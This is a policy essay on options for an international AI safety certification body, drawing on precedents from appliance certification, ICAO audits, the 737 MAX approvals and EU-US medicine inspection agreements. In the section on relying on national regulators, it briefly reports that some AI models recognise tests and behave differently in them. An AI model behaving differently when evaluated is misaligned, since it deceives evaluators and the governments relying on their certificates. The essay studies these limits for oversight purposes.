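# An International Certification Body for AI Safety Evaluations: Design Options and Precedents

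## What an international AI safety certificate could attest

An international certification body for AI safety would check advanced AI against a written standard and issue a certificate that governments in other countries could rely on. No such body exists. AI companies test their own models, and some government institutes and private evaluators under contract to the companies test them too. The discussion centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution with some of these functions. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that their statement did not create an agency or make testing compulsory.

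The idea of an international certificate and its vocabulary come from trades in which one country already relies on another's checks. The vocabulary is easier to learn with an ordinary object than with a language model.

### A kettle crosses a border

Say a Chinese factory wants to sell an electric kettle in Germany and Kenya. It first needs a standard, a written requirement or test method for judging the product. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical goods, has one for kettles of up to ten litres, *IEC 60335-2-15:2024*. According to the summary from IECEE, the IEC's certification system, the standard limits how hot the surfaces may get, sets requirements for the strength of the handle and includes a spillage test with salt. It generally does not take account of children playing with the appliance, so a correctly certified kettle can still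 scald a child who pulls it off the counter.

Next, a laboratory tests a sample. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the field's official vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. The counterpart in AI is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Someone must then compare the resulting measurement with the standard and decide whether the kettle meets it. If the decision is made independently of the manufacturer, a formal statement that the kettle meets the standard is a certification. The manufacturer's own statement is only a "declaration". A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it if the kettle stops meeting the standard.

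Accreditation is the usual reason to trust a certifier. It is a formal statement, also from a third party, that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. It is easy to confuse with certification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone. Outside bodies certify against its standards, some without accreditation, which is not compulsory.

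The German and Kenyan authorities have never seen the Chinese laboratory, but they can rely on its results through mutual recognition, in which authorities agree to accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates. Before such agreements, according to IECEE (2019), manufacturers had to repeat their tests for each new market and pay each time. China, Germany and Kenya all take part in the IECEE scheme, which now includes more than 50 countries, according to the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. A laboratory in China tests the kettle once for a certification body there, and certification bodies abroad use the report and certificate to grant their own national approvals.

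No global authority approves kettles under this system. Much of the trust behind it comes from peer evaluation, in which the certification bodies inspect one another, as the British Standards Institution (BSI), one of the participants, explains. Acceptance has limits, because countries declare national differences from the IEC standard and some add their own requirements.

### Five things a certificate could be about

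The kettle scheme works because the kettles the factory produces match the sample tested in the laboratory. With AI, it is much less obvious what the sample would be. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows almost anything to be the "object" of an assessment, including a process, a claim, a person or an organisation, and there are five serious candidates for AI.

The closest equivalent to certifying a product such as a kettle is certifying a model version. A health ministry deciding whether its hospitals may use a foreign model would learn from the certificate that this version, with these safeguards switched on, met a named standard on a given date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and people start using it differently. Japan's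 rules for government purchases of generative AI already account for such changes by requiring one verification before release and another after a major update, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Even on the day it was issued, the certificate could not guarantee that the model lacked a dangerous capability. Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, a limit that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats as basic. The issuer could honestly claim only that evaluators tried certain methods and did not find the dangerous capability. The ministry would also learn little from the certificate about whatever the hospital builds on top of the model. BSI chose to test finished applications when it launched a scheme for language-model applications in October 2026, because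 the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails change the results (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

A certificate could instead cover the developer's safety practices. Brundage and colleagues favour this wider view because a model that a company uses only internally can also cause harm. A product certificate would not cover such a model. An examination of the whole company would cover its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A foreign government would learn whether the developer does what it says it does, but not whether its latest model is dangerous.

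An international certificate would also need to state how thoroughly the auditors investigated, because "certified" could otherwise mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out significant deception, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The weaker kind of certificate covers only a company's management system. *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, by Arai and Jankovic, summarises the findings of a working group that wants certificates to link the management system to the product.

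A certificate could also cover the assessor, whoever examines the model or the developer. Certifying assessors is a form of accreditation, and it is needed because independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes as a possible conflict of interest. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists conditions an accreditor might check. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, and it should keep full editorial control.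 A foreign government would learn from accreditation whose reports are worth reading, but it would learn nothing new about any given model. Even a competent, honest assessor can write a poor report if the developer gives it too little access.

The most modest option is to certify a single test result. The certificate would state that a specific model, on a given date and under given settings, got a certain score on a test of a capability such as hacking, and that the laboratory ran the test properly. Governments that disagree about how safe is safe enough could share the measurement and still reach their own verdicts, which is roughly how the kettle report is used across borders. But each government would have to make that judgment without help from the certificate, including whether some other test would have given cause for alarm. This option also requires a test that a second laboratory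 could repeat. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies the lack of standard evaluation methods as a reason safety evidence is hard to verify or reproduce.

At the other end of the scale, the certificate could cover a country's regulator. Trager, Kreps and Harack propose this approach, called jurisdictional certification, for an International AI Organization in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A foreign government would learn that the developer's home country has rules that meet an international minimum and enforces them. It would then have to trust that regulator to oversee every model under its authority without seeing the models itself, including those of companies the home country may want to protect.

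A certificate can be firmer when it covers something narrower, but it then settles fewer questions. A test score is close to a fact, whereas the adequacy of a regulator is a judgement about an institution that people will dispute. A scheme can cover several objects at once, as the kettle scheme does by combining a test report, a product certificate and a check on the certifiers.

### Why national checks may not be enough

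People use frontier models far from where developers built them, and the models' supply chains cross borders. Trager and colleagues conclude that national rules alone will not suffice, because the harms can cross borders as well. Events in June 2026 showed how unequal the position of other countries is. The US government used export controls to end public access to two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this action unprecedented. About two weeks later, the government authorised the release of the company's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, points out that the White House made both decisions and that European officials complained publicly about depending on such decisions.

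Developers face a growing number of separate tests. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, for models that pose systemic risk. Japan works through its government purchasing rules, Britain has its own AI Security Institute, and the US government has pressed developers to hand over models a month before release. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* adds that governments, companies and research groups increasingly use their own methods, which makes results hard to compare. Developers do not yet carry the burden that kettle exporters did, because much of the testing is voluntary, as under Singapore's guidance, or applies only to government buyers. The argument from duplication therefore rests mostly on how the rules are likely to develop.

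The argument from capacity is stronger. Accascina counts two countries, the United States and Britain, that test frontier models before release through voluntary agreements with the laboratories, and asks why the other 191 states should go without. The count is higher if it includes joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what ten member institutes did in three exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. Singapore, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had run models in at least one exercise, while Kenya and Canada had no documented runs.

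In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The lead institute then ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments, and the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A shared certificate would spare Kenya the cost of a full testing laboratory. But unless Kenya had a say in how the tests work, it could end up relying on certified results that share the test designers' blind spots.

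Even a country with a first-rate institute depends on the developer's home government for access to unreleased models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to show such models to Britain's institute, and reversed that position only in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

### The case for leaving it to national regulators

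The June episode also supports the other side. One government judged two models dangerous and had them taken offline without convening anyone. Members of an international body would first have to agree on a standard, then agree again each time the technology outgrew it. If findings go stale in days or weeks, a slow certificate would describe a model that nobody uses any more. The EU officially sees no gap either. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), which also covers an appeal by about 400 scientists who disagree. Others take positions in between. The Atlantic Council, for example, prefers a network of institutes that develop common methods without central control.

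The more serious worry is that a certificate could create false confidence. A kettle that passes the spillage test will behave much the same way in a kitchen. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that with AI it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. This is partly because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. If the developer sees both kinds of behaviour and the regulator sees only the test record, evaluation becomes what *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls "safety theatre".

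An international certificate would make any such mistake more serious, because it would mislead everyone who had stopped testing because of it. An error in one country's test misleads only one regulator, and another may catch it. This seems a good reason to be wary of certifying a model as "safe". It seems a much weaker reason to oppose certifying a dated test result with its limits stated, as the kettle standard states its limits regarding children, though busy officials might not read them.

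### Legitimacy and enforcement

Even if the case for international certification prevails, the certifying body would still face two obstacles, legitimacy (who accepts its authority) and enforcement (what happens to those who fail its checks or stay out).

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models that the United States would lead. China had already called for a global organisation open to all countries, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* saw no clear reason why rivals would heed an American one. The only inducement was a market-access condition, a national rule that only certified products, companies or countries may sell, buy or operate in that country. In time, a model would have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would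 give the body a means of enforcement, but one that depends on American power and so does little for its legitimacy in Beijing.

Six countries and ten AI companies agreed to the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that Canada joined in November 2026. The companies accepted some independent testing. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, even among the signatories.

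## How civil aviation audits states and shares aircraft approvals

Civil aviation has faced the problems of legitimacy and enforcement since the 1940s. When an American-built aircraft on the Irish register lands in Nairobi, Kenyan officials rely on certificates they had no part in issuing. Two separate systems make this possible. In the first, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits whether each government can oversee its own airlines, airports and pilots. In the second, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft, not ICAO, approves the type, and other countries base their own approvals largely on that work.

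### When a country must accept foreign certificates

The 1944 Chicago Convention created ICAO. Its Article 33 requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another member gives to its own aircraft and crews, provided the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If the requirements are less strict, other countries may turn the aircraft away.

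The standards are not fully binding, because Article 38 allows a government that cannot or will not follow one to notify ICAO of the difference. When it amended its safety-management rules, ICAO described the result as "conditional binding force", meaning that a standard binds a state only as far as the state has not notified a difference. This makes the system easy to join, and the United States, China and Russia all belong. But other governments still have to find out what each member does in practice, because the notices cover only differences that a country admits to. They would not learn from the notices that a country had copied every standard into its laws but employed nobody to check aircraft.

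### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 to check what members do in practice. The auditors examine each state's aviation authority, not its airlines, against eight "critical elements" that ICAO sorts into two groups. Five require the state to put in place a basic aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and technical guidance. The other three require it to license operators, keep them under surveillance, and resolve safety problems.

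The auditors work through a long list of protocol questions. There were 790 in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, and each one tests a single critical element in one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. The burden of proof lies with the state. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The answers produce a percentage called effective implementation:

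effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A country that designs no aircraft skips the questions about aircraft design. If 700 of the 790 questions apply to a country and its authority satisfies 490 of those 700, the country scores 70 per cent. To raise the score, the authority must correct every deficiency listed in a finding, and ICAO must verify the evidence.

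Every question counts equally, so poor training records can lower a country's score as much as failing to pursue an airline that breaks the rules. ICAO now calculates a separate score from the priority questions, which bear most on operational safety, and urges states that do badly on them to act quickly.

Much of the programme's workforce is on loan. ICAO (2025) told its member states that 31 states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lent experts for short assignments between 2022 and 2024. The audits are therefore partly a peer evaluation run by a UN agency.

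The most serious result is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO raises when a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, putting international aviation at immediate risk. The concern is about the government's oversight and doesn't necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe. All member states receive the technical details. According to Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue* (2020), ICAO first posts a concern on a secure website and moves it to a public one only if it is still open after 90 days. At the end of 2024, nine concerns, one dating from 2018, remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

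Ordinary scores are easier to find. ICAO has an online viewer where anyone can compare countries with one another and with the global average.

### What the scores show

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average had reached 69 per cent in 2025. Individual states' scores vary widely. Singapore's own aviation authority, CAAS, reported in *Singapore's Aviation Safety Regime Robust and Effective* (2022) that the country had scored 99.7 per cent, the highest of any state up to then. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria in a January 2015 audit. Regions differ most in practical work such as resolving known safety problems, on which ICAO's Europe and North Atlantic region averaged 70 per cent at the end of 2024 and its western and central African region 36 per cent. Six states had never been audited: Dominica,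 Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

Governments have made more progress in setting up oversight than in carrying it out. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score on the five set-up elements rose by 9.6 points, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only 2 points, from 55.1 to 57.1 per cent. This matters to anyone copying the method, because laws and manuals are by far the easiest things for an outside auditor to verify.

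Scores can also be old. ICAO carried out 15 audits and six smaller validation missions in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* (2025). At that pace, auditing every member once would take almost 13 years, though ICAO chooses countries by risk rather than in strict rotation. The programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026), records seven postponements among the activities planned for 2025. In the same issue, the programme's new head, Serkan Simitcioglu, saw a need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO has not decided anything yet.

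A state's score can change considerably between audits. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years and found 50 cases in which the score rose, by 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by 15 points on average. ICAO took the net gain of about five points as evidence that the programme works. That may be right, but the same figures suggest that a state's last score is an unreliable guide to its present condition. Scores can also improve quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

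### Who acts on a bad result

ICAO cannot ground an airline or close a route. The penalties come from countries that control access to markets other countries' airlines want.

The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, seven years before ICAO's programme started. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries, not individual airlines, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A country gets Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and Category 2 if it does not, and the FAA publishes the list. The programme covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States with their own aircraft and crews, or want to. It also covers countries whose airlines codeshare with American airlines, which means that the American airline sells seats on their flights under its own flight code.

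Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but may not add new ones or carry a US airline's code. They may also face more inspections on the ground. If the country does not correct its problems within a reasonable time, the FAA can recommend that the US Department of Transportation suspend or revoke its airlines' permission to operate, according to a reference article, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*.

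The FAA rates countries against ICAO's standards but relies on its own inspections rather than ICAO's audits, and the two bodies' verdicts can differ for years. After Thailand's poor audit in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO declared a significant safety concern, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 that December. ICAO lifted its concern, the most urgent of its findings, in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, so Thai airlines could not expand in the American market for another seven and a half years.

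The European Union keeps a list of banned airlines, called the EU Air Safety List. Under a 2005 regulation, the European Commission decides which airlines are on it, with advice from EASA and a committee of national experts. They consider ICAO's audit findings alongside other evidence, including inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports. After the June 2025 update, the list barred 169 airlines, 142 of them because of weak oversight by the authorities of 17 countries.

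Unlike the American system, the European one can distinguish between airlines from the same country. In 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline. Two years later it readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and a few others that had shown they met the standards, while the rest stayed banned. It lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Under the American system, a good airline in a badly supervised country has to wait for its government to improve oversight. That is harsher on the airline, but it gives the country's strongest companies a reason to press for a better regulator.

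Either way, the countries imposing the penalty can say they are enforcing rules the offender helped write. This is a large part of why the audits are an attractive model for AI.

### Mexico's two years in Category 2

In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 because the country's oversight of its airlines fell short of ICAO's standards, according to the Associated Press' *FAA restores Mexico aviation to highest safety rating* (2023). Airways, an aviation magazine, reported 12 problems. It was Mexico's second downgrade, after one in 2010 that lasted about four months.

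Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to take their codes off Mexican-operated flights. The codeshare ban hurt Aeroméxico in particular, because its partner Delta could no longer sell seats on Aeroméxico flights under Delta's own code. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, and they faced less competition just as travel was recovering from the pandemic.

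The cost of this is hard to estimate. In *Mexico's Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting For* (2023), the investment manager Frank Holmes wrote of industry losses above $1 billion. Any such figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale, because it depends on guessing how many routes Mexican airlines would have opened in an unusually turbulent period.

The FAA, which had imposed the penalty, also helped Mexico get it lifted. It gave Mexico's aviation authority expertise and resources under technical assistance agreements and sent teams of experts several times, according to FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico also amended its civil aviation law. On 14 September 2023 the FAA restored Category 1, which allowed new routes and codeshares again.

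The episode looks like a success as enforcement, because the penalty was limited, the conditions for ending it were known, and the United States, which imposed it, helped to fix the faults. Its legitimacy is more questionable. The FAA both judged Mexico and advised it, and the US airlines that the FAA supervises stood to gain while their Mexican competitors waited for the penalty to end. There is no sign that this influenced the decision. But Mexico had no international body it could ask for a second opinion on the rating, and a country with a smaller market could not have put the same pressure on Mexico.

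### Do better audits mean fewer crashes?

ICAO's own evidence is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It compares the actual number with the number projected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest pre-1999 level while traffic grew. Actual accidents fall well below the projection after the audits begin.

The comparison cannot show how much the audits contributed. The projection assumes that nothing else would have made flying safer after 1999, although cockpit warning systems, engines and training all improved in those years. ICAO credits technology and other oversight measures along with its programme. The chart also covers the world as a whole, so it does not show whether countries with high scores have fewer accidents than countries with low ones, which a government needs to know before relying on a score.

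That second comparison would be difficult to make well. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents on about 38 million commercial flights, so nearly every country had none, whatever its score. A researcher would have to pool many years of accidents, and a country's score may change by 15 or 20 points over such a period. Rich countries also tend to have better-funded regulators, newer aircraft and better-equipped airports, so a researcher who relied on a simple correlation would credit the regulator with the effects of all three. Deaths are an even worse measure than accidents, since a single crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025.

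The audits can still be useful, because an authority with no qualified inspectors is a real problem even if no one can measure its effect on the accident rate. But no one can yet say how much a ten-point rise in a country's score improves safety, even though aviation has more activity to study and better accident data than almost any other industry.

### Approving an aircraft design

The second system deals with aircraft types. Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the aviation authority of the country where it was designed must issue a type certificate, which states that the design meets that country's airworthiness rules. Each aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate from the country where it is registered. The treaty obliges countries to recognise the certificates of individual aircraft but not foreign type certificates, so the main aviation powers have made bilateral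 agreements on accepting each other's type certificates.

The agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, shows how these agreements work. Boeing first applies to the FAA, which certifies the design. EASA then "validates" it, meaning it issues a European certificate without repeating all the American work. Its engineers concentrate on differences between European and American rules and on new or unusual features, and rely on the FAA for the rest. When Airbus sells in the United States, the two agencies switch roles.

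This avoids much duplicated testing. It also requires the second authority to know which parts of the design deserve its attention, which it learns mainly from the manufacturer and the first authority.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of a 1960s design, in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to read the aircraft's angle, although the aircraft had two.

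Boeing employees did much of the certification work. American law allows the FAA to delegate checks to a manufacturer's staff, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. These employees have closer ties to the manufacturer than the private certifiers that medical device makers hire. The FAA defends the practice by arguing that it could never employ enough specialists to examine every part of a modern airliner.

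During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots should be told still believed that the system worked only in rare, high-speed conditions, and they agreed to leave it out of the manuals and training. In an agreement with US prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. EASA had not examined MCAS closely either, because Boeing had not presented it as critical.

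On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots, who did not know the system existed, could not overcome it. The FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of an existing emergency procedure. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

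China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA told other authorities that it did not yet have data to justify grounding it. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the whole EU suspended flights anyway. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that no foreign authority had given the agency data that would warrant a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States followed later that day, citing the same data and new evidence from the crash site.

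| Authority | Stopped flights (2019) | Lifted its ban |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March | December 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March | February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March | November 2020 |

The authorities that acted first were the slowest to let the aircraft return. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, more than a year after their regulator accepted the changes.

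### What the investigators found

The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led the panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. It reported in October 2019.

The panel held that delegating work to the manufacturer need not compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in reviewing it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were good enough. The information existed but was scattered across many documents, and nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on some Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf, which it attributed partly to conflicting duties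 within the company.

Regulators handled the return to service differently from the original approval. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that his agency would do its own review, and its pilots flew their own tests a year later. The FAA's final changes made MCAS compare both sensors, limited it to one activation at a time and ensured that pilots could overpower it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Brazil accepted these changes within a week of the FAA.

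Canada and the EU wanted more, and both allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, which had added to the confusion on the accident flights. EASA also temporarily barred the aircraft from certain precision landings and got Boeing to commit to a further safeguard against faulty sensor readings. The aircraft therefore returned to service under somewhat different conditions in different places, which the agreements normally try to avoid.

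### The danger of relying on one lead certifier

Other countries' validations of the 737 MAX added very little to the FAA's check of the MCAS software. The foreign engineers relied on the American file to decide what to examine, and it did not point them to MCAS. Dozens of approvals around the world therefore rested on the same incomplete understanding of the software, and the number of approvals overstated how many people had independently examined it.

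The FAA was not a weak authority, either. It rated other countries' regulators, and it downgraded Mexico's two years after the second crash. Even a fair judgement that a regulator is competent in general is weak evidence that it understood a particular product.

Defenders of the system reply that it recovered because the other authorities had kept the power to refuse. If a world body had issued a single binding certificate, China could not have grounded the aircraft on its own, and every country would have had to wait for that body to admit its mistake. Bodies are often slow to admit that they were wrong to approve something. The FAA defended the aircraft for three days after the second crash, and it might well have done so for longer if it had not been almost alone.

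This is a good argument for keeping national powers of refusal, but it has limits. All those authorities had the same power after the Lion Air crash, yet for more than four months none of them used it to ground the aircraft. They still depended on the FAA and Boeing to understand what had gone wrong. By the time they refused, 346 people had died, and they acted only two days before the United States. These powers probably did more good later, when Canadian and European engineers examined the repairs themselves and asked for changes.

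That second kind of refusal requires engineers and test pilots who can critically examine a manufacturer's safety case. Any government can close its airspace quickly, but few have such staff, and the rest must decide whose review to trust. A refusal can also have motives other than safety. China and the United States were in a trade dispute for much of the period, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the long Chinese delay was about safety.

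The United States and Europe have since moved away from automatic trust. In December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. EASA said it would look more closely at American designs, starting with Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. EASA's engineers now repeat some of the work that the bilateral agreement was meant to make unnecessary.

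## How medicine regulators share inspections without a world licence

Medicine regulators have been more cautious than aviation authorities about relying on foreign approvals. No international body licenses medicines, so a company that wants to sell a new tablet in the United States, Japan and Kenya needs permission in all three. The US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) treats approval as a national decision partly because countries' needs differ. For example, Australia and New Zealand, which have intense sunlight and high rates of skin cancer, might judge a skin medicine differently from a country with a milder climate.

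Regulators share the work that comes before a licensing decision. They have agreed on much of the evidence a company must supply and on how to inspect a factory. Some also use each other's inspection reports instead of sending their own staff.

### Common rules for evidence and inspections

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to write common technical requirements. Its guideline on clinical trials, first agreed in 1996, sets ethical and scientific standards so that regulators in several countries can accept data from the same trial. ICH also designed a common format for applications, so a company can send much the same file to several regulators. ICH does not approve medicines itself, and the regulators may still reach different decisions.

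The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) similarly coordinates factory inspections. It grew out of a 1970 convention and has more than 50 member authorities. Their inspectors check good manufacturing practice, the controls meant to give every batch of a medicine the right identity, strength and purity. PIC/S publishes guidance, trains inspectors and reassesses its members' inspectorates, a form of peer evaluation. But members do not have to accept each other's inspections. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* notes that membership gives some assurance about the quality of inspections but is not mutual recognition. Regulators that want mutual recognition sign separate agreements, usually between two parties.

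### Why the first EU-US agreement stalled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. In 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement that was supposed to reduce this duplication. The FDA had three years from that December to assess whether the inspection systems of the 15 countries then in the EU were equivalent to its own.

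The agreement started slowly. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had not yet decided how to use the agreement's criteria to judge equivalence. The FDA expected to need about $10 million for the transition and the first year of operation, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff.

After several joint inspections, the FDA proposed recognising only some EU member states, but the EU refused, according to *End of TTIP?*, an article by ECA Academy, a training body for the drug industry. The European Commission (2004) reported little activity since the transition period ended in November 2001.

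American law was a further obstacle. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, the FDA needed a company's written consent to share certain kinds of trade secrets in inspection reports with foreign governments. A European inspector could therefore receive an American report with important passages blacked out, which made it a poor substitute for a visit.

### Assessing the inspectorates one by one

The second attempt began in 2014, when the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits, in which European inspectors check one another's national authorities. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that the auditors used 78 indicators based on the PIC/S assessment programme and accompanied the audited authority's inspectors to a working factory.

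The two sides then replaced the part of the 1998 agreement that dealt with medicines. *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) required the FDA to decide whether each European authority was "capable". An authority could be capable even if its procedures differed from the FDA's. A capable authority has the legal power to inspect, manages conflicts of interest, employs trained inspectors, has enough resources and can act against poor-quality medicines.

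Each European authority sent the FDA an audit report, four inspection reports, training files for the inspectors involved, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire and a list of the factories it oversaw. The FDA had to decide within 70 days of receiving a translation. It set up two teams so it could assess two authorities at a time. The EU had only the FDA to assess. It audited the agency, compared the two sets of rules and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections of human medicines were equivalent to its own.

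The agreement also had deadlines. Mutual recognition would start on 1 November 2017 if the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities by then. The whole arrangement would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not finished assessing the rest, provided they had sent their paperwork on time. The FDA recognised Britain and seven of today's member states on the first date. Germany followed in June 2019, and Slovakia was the last on 11 July, four days before the deadline.

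"Complete" recognition still had gaps. The country list in FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* excludes sterile medicines from Malta's recognition and limits Slovakia's to factories dedicated to a single, chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Such limits probably helped the two sides get past the dispute that had ended the first attempt, because the EU could say that the FDA had recognised every member, while the FDA did not have to trust every inspectorate with every kind of factory.

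### What each side agreed to accept

The agreement defines accepting an inspection document as relying on its "factual findings". If French inspectors report that a factory failed to investigate a contaminated batch, the FDA can treat that as established without sending anyone to France, but it does not have to take the same action as the French. The EU can issue a statement of non-compliance, after which the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU. An FDA warning letter is only advisory, though the agency also has stronger tools.

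According to the National Academies, most other agreements of this kind rely mainly on certificates, with the inspection report available on request. The FDA does not issue such certificates, so the EU-US agreement relies on the reports themselves. A report gives a foreign regulator a basis for disagreeing with the inspector's conclusion, which is all a certificate provides.

Either side can reject a particular document if, for example, the report is inconsistent or patients' medicines turn out to be defective. Either side can also inspect a factory itself or suspend its recognition of an authority. To remain recognised, each European authority must undergo an audit every five to six years, and the FDA may observe it. The EU carried out nine audits under the programme in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors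 Working Group* (2026).

Recognition has expanded slowly, as EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) shows:

| Products | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most human medicines and their active ingredients | Covered, with every EU country recognised since July 2019 |
| Most animal medicines | Covered since May 2023; the FDA finished its assessments in May 2026 |
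| Human vaccines and medicines made from plasma | Not yet covered |
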